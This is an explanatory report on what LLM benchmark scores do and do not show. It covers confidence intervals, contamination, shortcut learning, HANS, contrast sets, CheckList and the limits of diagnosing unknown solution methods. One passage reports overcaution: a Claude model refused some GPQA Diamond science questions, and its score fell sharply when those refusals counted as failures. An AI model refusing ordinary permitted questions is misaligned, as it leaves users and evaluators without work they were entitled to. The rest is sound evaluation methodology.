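# Interpreting language benchmark scores when the model's solution method is unknown

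## What a benchmark score is and what it guarantees

A language benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to measure how well a language model performs. The result is usually a single percentage. Developers publish these percentages when they release a model, buyers compare them, and researchers treat them as evidence that models have gained some ability, such as reading comprehension or mathematical reasoning. The percentage measures how often the model was right, not how it reached its answers, so two models can get the same score by entirely different methods.

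Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace the modern form of benchmarking to the late 1980s. After years of unmet promises about machine translation and vision, DARPA, the US defence research agency, began to fund work on concrete problems, with public data for building a system and separate, unseen data for testing it. Most of what a score can guarantee still depends on that separation.

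### From answers to a percentage

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 reading questions, each with a short passage and four options, one of which is right. A model answers 840 correctly, so it scores 84%. Each question, together with its marking rule, is an *item*. In one item, the passage describes a harbour town that moved its market from Saturdays to Thursdays after the weekend ferry stopped running. The question is why the town moved the market. The right option is "shoppers from the islands could no longer get there on a Saturday", and the wrong ones are "bad weather", "a strike" and "higher rents".

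The model receives all this as plain text. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) shows a typical template: an instruction to choose the correct answer, the passage, the question, the options lettered A to D, and a request to reply with the letter only. A program compares the letter with the answer key and records 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The score is the average of these values. Random guessing would get about 250 of the 1,000 questions right, so the baseline for this test is 25%.

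The 84% score depends partly on luck in the choice of questions, so another 1,000 questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for estimating this variation. For a score *s* on *n* independent right-or-wrong items, the standard error is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), which here is √(0.84 × 0.16 / 1,000), or about 1.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 81.7% to 86.3%.

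Reading tests often need a wider interval because several questions share a passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may miss them all. Miller found that accounting for this grouping raised the standard error by a tenth on RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage, and tripled it on DROP, which has about sixteen. If the invented benchmark were as heavily grouped as DROP, its interval would run from about 77% to 91%.

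Even the wider interval has a narrow scope. *New Report* on statistical models for AI evaluation, published in 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, separates accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. For the fixed list of 1,000 questions, the count of 840 is exact for that run, and only the variation between repeated runs has to be estimated. The 1.2-point figure applies to the wider population, so its meaning depends on which questions count as similar.

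### What a held-out score predicts

Benchmark scores rest on what statisticians call the holdout method, which means keeping some data back while building a model and then testing the model on it. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out three conditions under which the test score is a sound estimate of the average score on new items. The test items must be independent of the model, which means, among other things, that nobody used them to train it. They must also be independent random draws from a single source, and there must be enough of them. If all three conditions hold, the invented model should correctly answer about 84% of further questions from the same source, whatever its method. The conditions don't justify any prediction about questions from other sources.

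Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, tested whether scores on SQuAD, a reading benchmark built from Wikipedia articles, carry over to new questions about Wikipedia and about other kinds of text. They repeated the original procedure for collecting questions on fresh Wikipedia passages, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, and ran more than 100 existing systems on the results. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100. On the fresh Wikipedia passages, scores differed from the originals by an average of only 1.5 points, even though developers had been competing on the old test for years. Scores fell by an average of 3.8 points on the newspaper articles, 14.0 on the Reddit posts and 17.4 on the Amazon reviews.

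The obvious explanation for the drops would be harder text, so the researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves. Their scores fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points. The systems' method therefore depended on Wikipedia more than the human readers' method did. Those systems predate current models, so the size of the drops doesn't show how a 2026 model would perform. But no confidence interval calculated from the original test could have revealed the risk of a 17-point fall.

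The order of the systems held up much better than their scores, and this seems to be common. Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, observes that model rankings on the image benchmark ImageNet carry over to many other datasets, but accuracy does not, even between similar datasets. "Model A reads better than model B" was therefore often a safer conclusion than "model A reads correctly 84% of the time". Hardt thinks the rankings are now in doubt too, because of how developers train large language models.

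### What goes into a large language model's answer

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a large set of numerical connections that training adjusts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual stages of training. In pre-training, developers run the network on billions or trillions of examples from across the internet, and an algorithm corrects the connections when its output is wrong. For text, the network learns to predict what comes next. Post-training then adjusts the network further with smaller sets of chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others.

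Benchmarks used to come with their own training sets, and anyone could check that the test items were not in them. With an LLM, as Hardt notes, evaluators neither know nor control what the model was trained on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise describes disclosure about training data as limited and inconsistent. Outsiders therefore have to take the first of the three conditions, independence, on trust. Contamination (the presence of test items or their answers in the training data) would violate it. One remedy is to keep the items secret. NIST announced a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers cannot access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (2026).

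A score also depends on the conditions of the test, including the prompt (the text that sets out the task) and whether the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, as many current LLMs do. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested twelve LLMs on three multiple-choice benchmarks with and without such reasoning. The reasoning raised accuracy significantly in 25 of the 36 pairings of model and benchmark.

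Evaluators may also allow tools, such as a web browser or the means to run code. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model a set of grid puzzles as images. It solved 5.6% of them without tools and 29.2% when it could write and run Python programs. Models with internet access may also search for the answers, according to draft NIST guidance reported by Executive Gov. The 84% is therefore the score of a model with a particular prompt, reasoning allowance and set of tools, and a published score that omits these details is hard to interpret.

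### Three models that score 84%

Suppose now that three different models each answer 840 of the invented 1,000 questions correctly.

The *reading model* works out the answer from the passage. It succeeds on 787 items, guesses on the other 213 and gets 53 of those right by chance.

The *option-cue model* does not use the passage. The question writers tended to make the right option longer and more specific than the wrong ones, as in the item about the market, and on 787 items that cue picks out the right answer. On the rest, the options look alike, so the model guesses, with the same 53 successes.

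The *leaked-answers model* had 787 of the questions, with their answers, in its training text. It reproduces those answers and guesses the others.

A model's *solution strategy* is the method it uses to get from an item to its answer. *Rival strategies* are those that would produce the same or nearly the same score on a given test. These three produce the same score on the original items but different scores on new material. The models and the figures below are invented.

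| Model | Original 1,000 items | New items, same writers and source | New items from other texts, no cue in the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 84% | about 84% | about 80% |
| Option-cue | 84% | about 84% | about 25% |
| Leaked-answers | 84% | about 25% | about 25% |

The original score fails to predict how the leaked-answers model will do on new questions, because the test items were never independent of the model. It does predict how the option-cue model will do, because the same writers leave the same cue in their next 1,000 questions and the model finds it there. Testing on a fresh random sample from the same source, the standard safeguard, therefore cannot distinguish the option-cue model from the reading model, however large the sample.

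*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) demonstrates this with a network that learned to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes switched positions. It had learned to use position, whereas a person would have used shape. A *shortcut* is a strategy that gives right answers on the test items but fails on other items that require the ability being tested. Animals take shortcuts too. The paper describes rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were in fact smelling the paint.

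Both suspect models have milder real counterparts. When Balepur and colleagues withheld the questions and showed only the options, all twelve LLMs still scored well above chance. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. Some of the written reasoning was shallow. In one case, the model chose the only option that was not a kitchen item. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false options or inferred the missing question, and a teacher might well count those as the skills under test. Success without the question is therefore a reason to suspect a shortcut, but it does not prove that the model used one.

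Leaked answers can inflate a benchmark score. *BeyondBench* (2025) reports that deliberately training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the test items of the mathematics benchmark MATH raised its score on them from 52.4% to 97.8%. Accidental exposure probably has a much smaller effect. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical multiple-choice questions, models scored 7.4 points higher on average on questions they could reconstruct from memory than on those they could not. The questions they could reconstruct may also have been easier or covered better-known material, which could explain part of the gap.

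Real models probably mix their strategies. A hypothetical fourth model might answer 500 items correctly by reading, 200 from cues in the options and 87 from memory, then guess on the remaining 213, again for a total of 840 correct. On fresh items from the same source, it would lose the help of memory and score about 77.5%. If the cues were also removed, it would score about 62.5%. Whether such a model "really reads" has no yes-or-no answer, but an evaluator can measure what share of its score remains after each change.

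These problems matter to all but the few users who know that the test items did not leak and whose future questions will come from the same writers and source. For those few, the option-cue model is as good as the reading model. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) argues that benchmarks stand in for tasks that are similar but not identical to their items, and that a high score means little without reason to think it predicts success on those tasks. A law firm could not rely on the option-cue model to read contracts, for example, because contracts have no answer options from which the model could take cues.

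### Performance and competence

Most people want a benchmark score to be evidence of a *capability*, a general ability such as understanding a passage or drawing valid inferences. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, for example by treating a good score on a mathematics benchmark as a general ability to reason mathematically. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the term to psychological testing.

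Cognitive scientists have long described this gap as the difference between *performance* and *competence*. Performance is what a person or system does on a test, and competence is the underlying ability that the test is meant to reveal. Noam Chomsky made the distinction famous in the study of language. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* gives the extreme example of someone whose view is blocked, who cannot read the page but has not lost the ability to read. The psychologist Chaz Firestone has applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* summarises his argument that differences in how researchers give a task to each can hide what either can do.

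The option-cue model has high performance but no reading competence. Beger and colleagues looked for the same mismatch in real models by asking for both the solution to a grid puzzle and the rule behind it in words. o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles when they were given as text, with numbers standing for colours, while people working from images solved 73.0%. But the models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's rules did. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the colours that occurred least often and chose the one with the second-lowest code number, which gave the right answer for that row but would fail on most others.

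When the puzzles were presented as images, the models' accuracy collapsed, yet a substantial share of their rules described the intended idea correctly. The models often misjudged the size of the grid and could not turn a correct rule into a correct drawing. Judging by accuracy alone would therefore overestimate their abstract reasoning on the text puzzles and underestimate it on the images.

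## How diagnostic test sets exposed shortcuts in earlier models

The option-cue model is hypothetical, but researchers found real models using similar methods well before today's LLMs appeared. Their main tool was the *diagnostic test set*, whose items are built so that a model using a specific shortcut gives a predictable wrong answer. Most of this work concerned one task, natural language inference. The scores of these older models don't show what a 2026 model can do, but the reasoning that led from scores to a shortcut is still worth studying because it was unusually rigorous.

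### Does one sentence follow from another?

In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and decides how the hypothesis relates to the premise. The answer is *entailment* if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, *contradiction* if it must be false, and *neutral* if it could be either. For example, "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him", and "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". Given a premise that the speaker lives in Carrollton, "I have a house in Carrollton" is neutral, because the speaker may or may not own a home there.

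These pairs come from MNLI, a dataset of about 425,000 pairs whose premises range from fiction to telephone calls. An older dataset, SNLI, has about 550,000 pairs and takes its premises from photo captions. For both, paid online workers saw a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one for each possible answer. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) cites the view that solving the task perfectly would take human-level understanding of language.

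### Right answers without the first sentence

The task is about the relation between two sentences, so a model that sees only the hypothesis should do little better than one that always gives the most common answer. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues checked this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) by training and testing a simple text classifier on hypotheses alone. The classifier treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, where always giving the most common answer scores 34.3%. On MNLI, where that baseline scores about 35%, it scored 53.9% on items from the same genres as its training data and 52.3% on items from other genres.

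Poliak and colleagues ran the same kind of test in the same year with a different classifier and ten datasets. Their classifier did better than always guessing the most common answer on six of the ten, scoring 69.0% on SNLI and 55.5% on MNLI. A test that withholds part of each item is called a *partial-input test*, and evaluators now use it on LLM benchmarks too.

The cues came from the way the workers wrote. An easy way to contradict a premise is to add a negation, so words such as "nobody", "never" and "nothing" predicted contradiction. An easy way to write something that must be true is to be more general than the premise, so "animal" and "instrument" predicted entailment. A premise rarely establishes reasons or purposes, so mentioning them predicted neutral. Gururangan and colleagues traced some of these habits to the instructions. For a premise about two dogs running through a field,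 the sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors", and workers reused both "animals" and "outdoors" in their own entailments. Even "cat" predicted contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

A dataset may allow a shortcut that a particular model does not use. To see whether full models relied on the cues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test items into "easy" ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models scored 87.6% on the easy MNLI items and 64.1% on the hard ones. The gap suggests that the model relied heavily on the cues, although the hard items may also have required more difficult inferences. The 64.1% suggests that the model also used other information, because the cues the classifier had learned pointed to the wrong answer on every hard item.

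*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) took a more direct route.

In that 2020 work, the researchers trained models on full premise-hypothesis pairs and removed the premise only at test time. BERT, a Google language model pre-trained on a large body of text and then trained further on one task, fell to 35.5% accuracy, about what a model would score by always giving the most common answer. Two similar models, RoBERTa and XLNet, did the same, while an older type of network still scored 45.2%. The researchers concluded that BERT and its relatives were not exploiting the cues. The test may not support that conclusion, because a missing premise is unlike anything in the training data and could push a model towards one answer whatever the hypothesis contains.

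Newer models can still use these cues. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed every noun from the test items and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each of eight LLMs kept. The seven that answered directly kept 36% to 70% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models and so left fewer cues. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, but it was tested on only 400 items per task.

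The LLMs' memory of the old items could have explained the difference, so the researchers also made 368 new pairs from text written after 1 September 2026. When the researchers removed nouns from the new items, all eight LLMs kept more of their accuracy on items in MNLI's style than on items without its cues. When they instead removed function words such as "not", which carry many of the cues, the LLMs kept more of their accuracy on the items without the cues.

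### HANS: three named shortcuts

Hypothesis-only tests show that a dataset contains cues, but they don't identify the method a particular model uses. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) instead started with three shortcuts they expected models to learn from MNLI, then built items on which each shortcut would give the wrong answer. These items make up HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). The shortcuts, called heuristics in the paper, all lead to the answer "entailment".

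| Heuristic | Assumption | Item on which it fails | MNLI training items in favour | MNLI training items against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 1,274 | 72 |
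| Constituent | A premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 1,004 | 58 |

Each heuristic in the table is a special case of the one above it, so the larger counts include the smaller ones. The counts are a reason to expect models to learn these shortcuts. When the lexical overlap heuristic applied to a training example, it gave the right answer 89% of the time. It failed on 261 examples, but in 133 of those the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these by learning a separate rule about negation and keep the overlap heuristic for everything else. That left 128 counterexamples in a training set of 392,702.

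For each heuristic, the researchers wrote five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. One template pairs "The [noun] by the [other noun] [verb]" with "The [other noun] [verb]", as in "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". They generated 1,000 items from each template, 30,000 in all.

The researchers also tried to rule out other explanations for a model's success or failure. Every noun in the core vocabulary was a plausible subject or object for the verbs. This excluded pairs like "The student read the book" and "The book read the student", where a model could reject the second sentence simply because it is absurd. The researchers also chose verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the MNLI training data in each construction they needed. If "believed" had appeared only in phrases like "believed the man", a model could not fairly be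 expected to handle "believed the lawyer saw the officer".

HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so "neutral" and "contradiction" both count as non-entailment. Each label is correct for half the items, so chance accuracy is 50%.

### From wrong answers to a shortcut

The researchers trained four models on MNLI. On MNLI's own test, DA, which ignored word order, scored 72%. ESIM, which read the words in sequence, scored 77%. SPINN, which combined the words according to a diagram of the sentence's grammar, scored 67%, and BERT scored 84%. The table below compares the models' accuracy on HANS with the accuracy different strategies would produce. Each range gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the three heuristics.

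| | Items where the heuristic is right | Items where the heuristic is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *Predicted:* correct inference | near 100% | near 100% |
| *Predicted:* heuristic | 100% | 0% |
| *Predicted:* guessing | 50% | 50% |
| *Observed:* DA | 97–100% | 1–3% |
| *Observed:* ESIM | 98–100% | 1–2% |
| *Observed:* SPINN | 93–96% | 2–11% |
| *Observed:* BERT | 95–99% | 4–16% |
| *Observed:* online workers | 75% | 77% |

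The models were almost always wrong in the right-hand column and almost always right in the other, which is the pattern the heuristics would produce. If the sentences had just been confusing, the models should have made mistakes in both columns, with accuracy closer to 50% in each.

The human results support this reading. The 95 online workers averaged 76% on HANS, while similar workers had scored 92% on MNLI, so HANS was the harder test. But their errors were split about equally between the two kinds of item. Three linguists who had not heard of the project averaged 97%.

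The figures in the table have another possible explanation. In every HANS item, all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise, so a model that answered "entailment" to any short sentence about doctors and lawyers would produce the same figures without paying attention to overlap. Ruling this out requires items with less overlap. McCoy and colleagues point to earlier work by Naik and colleagues, who added "and true is true" to MNLI hypotheses to reduce the overlap without changing the right answer. Those tests also provided evidence of the overlap heuristic.

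### How far the diagnosis held

BERT's accuracy varied among the item types included in these averages. It scored 39% on items such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" followed by "The presidents saw the tourists". It scored 0% on items that swapped the subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" followed by "The artist mentioned the senators". A model that always assumed entailment when the words overlapped would have scored 0% on both types, so BERT's strategy was closer to following that heuristic with some exceptions.

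Even that description applied to only one training run. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, varying only the order of the training examples and the starting values of the final layer. All the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. On the overlap items where the heuristic is wrong, they ranged from 5% to 55%, and on the subject-object swaps from 0% to 66%. The copies had learned different strategies that barely affected their MNLI scores, so a claim that "BERT uses the overlap heuristic" needs evidence from more than one run.

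The copies also differ internally. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues about the loss landscape, which maps a network's error for every possible setting of its connections. The copies that did well on the HANS overlap items lay in a separate basin of that landscape from those that failed them, although MNLI scores did not distinguish the two groups.

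Researchers still use HANS in this way. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, reports that BERT with ordinary training averaged 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on the overlap items where the heuristic is wrong. The spread around the 9.5% average was about as large as the average itself.

If a lack of suitable training examples caused the failure, adding some should fix it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen retrained their models on MNLI plus 30,000 new items from the HANS templates, equal to about 8% of the original training set. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, and ESIM scored 99% on one part and 100% on the rest. DA, which has no access to word order, scored only 26% on the overlap items where the heuristic is wrong. The original failures of BERT and ESIM therefore did not come from a limit on what such networks could learn.

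To test whether the models had merely memorised the templates, the researchers repeated the retraining with some templates held back. BERT's accuracy on items like "Probably the artists saw the authors", which does not entail "The artists saw the authors", rose from 8% to 84% although the retraining had included no items of that type. But its accuracy fell from 100% to 0% on passive sentences where entailment was the right answer. The added items had included passives only where the answer was non-entailment, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, answering "non-entailment" for every passive premise.

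In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) considered two explanations for BERT's errors. BERT may have lacked usable information about who did what to whom, or it may have had that information but failed to apply it because MNLI so rarely required it. If the second explanation is right, training on a few examples of one construction should improve results on others.

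In one study, researchers swapped the subject and object in sentences from MNLI, turning "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" into "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". Adding 1,215 such examples to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on test items where word overlap wrongly suggests entailment from 28% to 73%, while its MNLI score stayed at 84%. Accuracy also rose from 41% to 89% on sentences with prepositional phrases, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", although none of the added examples targeted them. On passive sentences, accuracy reached only 13%.

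BERT therefore seems to have already had much of the relevant competence, except possibly for passives. HANS correctly showed what the model did, but its score was a poor measure of what BERT could learn to do with a little more training.

A pass on HANS is harder to interpret than a failure. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested the retrained BERT, which scored 100% on HANS, on a separate set of comparisons in which swapping the two things compared changes the meaning. Where the overlap heuristic gave the wrong answer, retraining raised accuracy from 28% to 73% on short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% on long ones. The perfect HANS score ruled out the three listed heuristics on sentences like those in HANS, but it didn't show how the model would handle longer sentences or other constructions.

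### Contrast sets and CheckList

Writing items for HANS required first guessing the shortcut. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method that doesn't require such a guess. Experts on a dataset make small changes to items from its test set, usually altering the right answer. They work without consulting a model so that the changes don't reflect one model's weaknesses. An original item and its edited versions form a *contrast set*, and a model is consistent on the set only if it gets every version right.

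One of the ten datasets was DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic over a passage. For example, the editors changed "shortest" to "longest" or exchanged the dates of two events. A leading system's F1 score dropped from 79.9 on the original test to 54.2 on the edited items. In 39.0% of the sets, it answered the original item and all its edited versions correctly. The researchers did not check human performance on DROP. On four of the other datasets, they answered original and edited items themselves and scored between 0.4 and 6.8 points lower on the edited ones, so those edits had not made the items much harder for people.

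A failure on a contrast set shows that the model's method goes wrong close to a familiar item, but does not identify the method. Success proves even less, because no editor can write every possible variation. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets, like ordinary test sets, have only negative predictive power. Evaluators now edit LLM benchmark items on similar principles.

CheckList, from Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrows from software testing. The tester draws up a grid with capabilities down the side, such as handling negation or the order of events, and three types of test across the top:

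- A *minimum functionality test* uses simple items aimed at one behaviour. A model that rates the mood of a text should mark "I didn't love the food" as negative.
- An *invariance test* changes something that should not matter, such as the name of a city in a complaint to an airline.
- A *directional expectation test* makes a change with a known effect. Adding "You are lame" to the complaint should not make its rating more positive.

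The researchers applied the grid to models that judge whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing. BERT scored 91.1% on the standard benchmark and RoBERTa 91.3%. One minimum functionality test used pairs that differed only in "before" and "after", such as whether it is unhealthy to eat before 10pm and whether it is unhealthy to eat after 10pm. BERT wrongly judged 98.0% of these pairs to be duplicates, and RoBERTa 34.4%. BERT's result looks like another case of reliance on word overlap, but the test could not confirm this because a model that had never learned the difference between "before" and "after" would fail in the same way.

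### What made the inference work

The step from HANS scores to a named shortcut rested on four conditions.

The researchers knew the training set, so they could count the examples that supported or contradicted each heuristic. These counts gave them reason to expect, before testing, that the models would use the heuristics. They could also check that the verbs appeared in the right constructions in the training data, and add examples to see whether the failure went away.

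The earlier models had one task, and training on MNLI had taught them what the three answers meant, so their wrong answers were unlikely to come from misunderstanding the instructions. Models without such training may misunderstand them. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama and Mistral models that had only been pre-trained. With no worked examples in the prompt, they did rather poorly on HANS, MNLI and SNLI. One example improved their accuracy significantly, and several more improved it further. A low HANS score from one of these models with no examples therefore could not have been attributed to the overlap heuristic.

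The shortcut, known as the lexical overlap heuristic, was to assume entailment if every word of the hypothesis is in the premise. Because this rule gives a definite answer for each item, the researchers could predict which answers would be wrong. From a vaguer suspicion that the models "did not really understand", they could have predicted low accuracy but not which items the models would get wrong.

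HANS contained thousands of items on which the heuristic and the correct rule disagree. Such items are rare in ordinary test sets. In the MNLI training data, only 261 of 392,702 items contradicted the lexical overlap heuristic. With so few of these items, 100 copies of BERT could differ by 50 points on HANS's overlap items and still score within 1.2 points of one another on MNLI.

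## Why that reasoning does not carry over directly to large language models

HANS could identify the shortcut a model was using because its evaluators knew a good deal about the model before they tested it. Evaluators of an LLM usually know much less. They can still run HANS on it, and failure on only the items where word overlap misleads would suggest that the LLM relies on word overlap. But most LLM benchmarks do not target a specific shortcut, and LLMs also differ from the models first tested on HANS.

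| | HANS and models trained on MNLI | Typical LLM benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 392,702 known examples, which researchers could count and add to | Vast and mostly undisclosed |
| Tasks | One, with answers whose meaning the model learned in training | Many, each explained in the prompt |
| Suspected method | A fixed rule that gives one answer per item | Unknown, and possibly different for each item |
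| Test items | Thousands on which the rule and correct inference disagree | Usually chosen for subject and difficulty |
| Abilities in question | Inference between two sentences | No complete list |

### Predicting a shortcut without the training data

Without a training set in which to count examples, as McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen did, evaluators have to guess what a model has learned.

Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, assumed that LLMs had trained on official technical standards and also on internet text that uses the same terms loosely. They therefore predicted that the models would accept nearly every correct definition because they had memorised it, but would struggle to reject subtly false ones. To test this, they took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of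 each by deleting a phrase or swapping words. The definition of "hyperparameter", for example, lost the phrase "of a neural network".

Both predictions failed. The five models, which included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, were much better at rejecting false definitions than at accepting true ones. The standard may not have been in their training data, or they may not have retained it. The prompt may also have encouraged fault-finding. It asked whether a "technical definition" was correct without mentioning the standard, and other glossaries word their definitions differently. Outsiders cannot search the training data of Claude or GPT, or retrain the models, to decide between these explanations.

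### One model, many tasks

An LLM not trained on a particular task may misunderstand the prompt or decline to answer. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond when another Claude model answered the questions it refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The lower score is a poor measure of Fable 5's knowledge of science.

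The range of tasks has also changed what people infer from a score. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) compares LLMs with a program that classifies X-rays. People take the program's high score only as a sign of how it will do on similar X-rays, but they take an LLM's high exam score as evidence that it understands the subject. Evaluators of LLMs are therefore trying to support a broader claim while knowing less about the model.

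### Methods that change from item to item

Average scores on HANS could reveal a shortcut because the models applied roughly the same rule to thousands of items. If a model's method varies from item to item, its average score may not reflect any of the methods it used.

In the grid puzzles that Beger and colleagues gave to three models, methods varied both between models and between puzzles. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude Sonnet 4 stated that rule. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the objects by size, then by the code number of their colour, and removed the first two. Its rule fitted all the worked examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. OpenAI's o3 removed all the smallest objects, which did not fit the examples. In the puzzle about the colour in the middle of a row, however, o3 stated the intended rule, while Claude and Gemini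 relied on how often each colour occurred. Claude and o3 therefore each found the intended rule in only one of the two puzzles.

A stated rule may not be the one the model used, although the answers matched the stated rules in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked. In her essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell, one of Beger's co-authors, reports that overall, when the models answered correctly, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people.

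Even on a single puzzle, one right answer is weak evidence that a model has found the rule. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,600 new puzzles of this type with ten test grids each. The best of the downloadable models they tested solved 63.5% of the individual grids. If it had been equally likely to solve every grid, it would have solved all ten in only about 1% of puzzles (0.635 to the power of 10). If it had either mastered each rule or missed it completely, it would have solved all ten in about 63%. The best result was just under 24%, which suggests dependable rules on some puzzles and inconsistent success on others. Some failures may have been slips, because one wrong cell made a whole grid wrong.

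LLMs can also devise a method while they answer. When Beger and colleagues presented puzzles as images and allowed Python, the models often wrote programs with computer-vision libraries to help read the grid. Although researchers could write down BERT's likely heuristics in advance, they could not list every program an LLM might write.

Some hypotheses about LLMs are too general to replace a named shortcut. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati suggests that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning that draws on the many written solutions in their training data. The idea is plausible, and it implies that models should do worse on unfamiliar problems. But unlike the overlap heuristic, it doesn't predict which items a model will get wrong. Evaluators also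 can't be sure which problems are unfamiliar without access to the training data.

### Unknown methods and unknown abilities

Evaluators of LLMs may not know how a model reached its answers or what it is able to do, and learning one does not settle the other. HANS revealed BERT's method, but only further training showed that BERT could handle word order much better than its score suggested. The reverse happened in May 2026, when an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. The proof established that the model could solve such a problem, but its method is harder to establish because, as Quanta Magazine reports, OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning.

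| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| **Method unknown** | The model may fail on other items, where its method stops working | The evaluator cannot tell what went wrong or which other items will be affected |
| **Abilities unknown** | The model may have relied on a different ability from the one the test was meant to measure | The model may lack the ability, or may have it and not have used it |

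Evaluators can only rule out the solution methods they think of, so a high score may come from one they missed. Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, tapped out the answers to arithmetic problems. As Mitchell recounts, observers suspected the trainer of passing him the answers, but the horse could perform without the trainer. An official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading people's expressions to tell when to stop tapping, so he could get the cue from questioners other than his trainer.

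Low scores can mislead too. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested three small models on SimpleToM, a set of two-option questions about characters in short stories. Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.5% overall, about what guessing would give, but it scored 99.4% on what a character knew or believed, 28.9% on what the character would do next and 26.2% on judging the character's behaviour.

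Guessing would have scored about 50% on each kind of question, so the lower scores on the last two mean that something was leading the model to wrong answers. They do not show what it was. When the prompt included a reminder of the character's state of mind, accuracy on questions about what the character would do rose from 28.9% to 63.2%, so the original score had understated what the model could achieve. Saxena and colleagues point out that this does not prove the model already had all the knowledge it needed, because the reminder may have supplied some of it.

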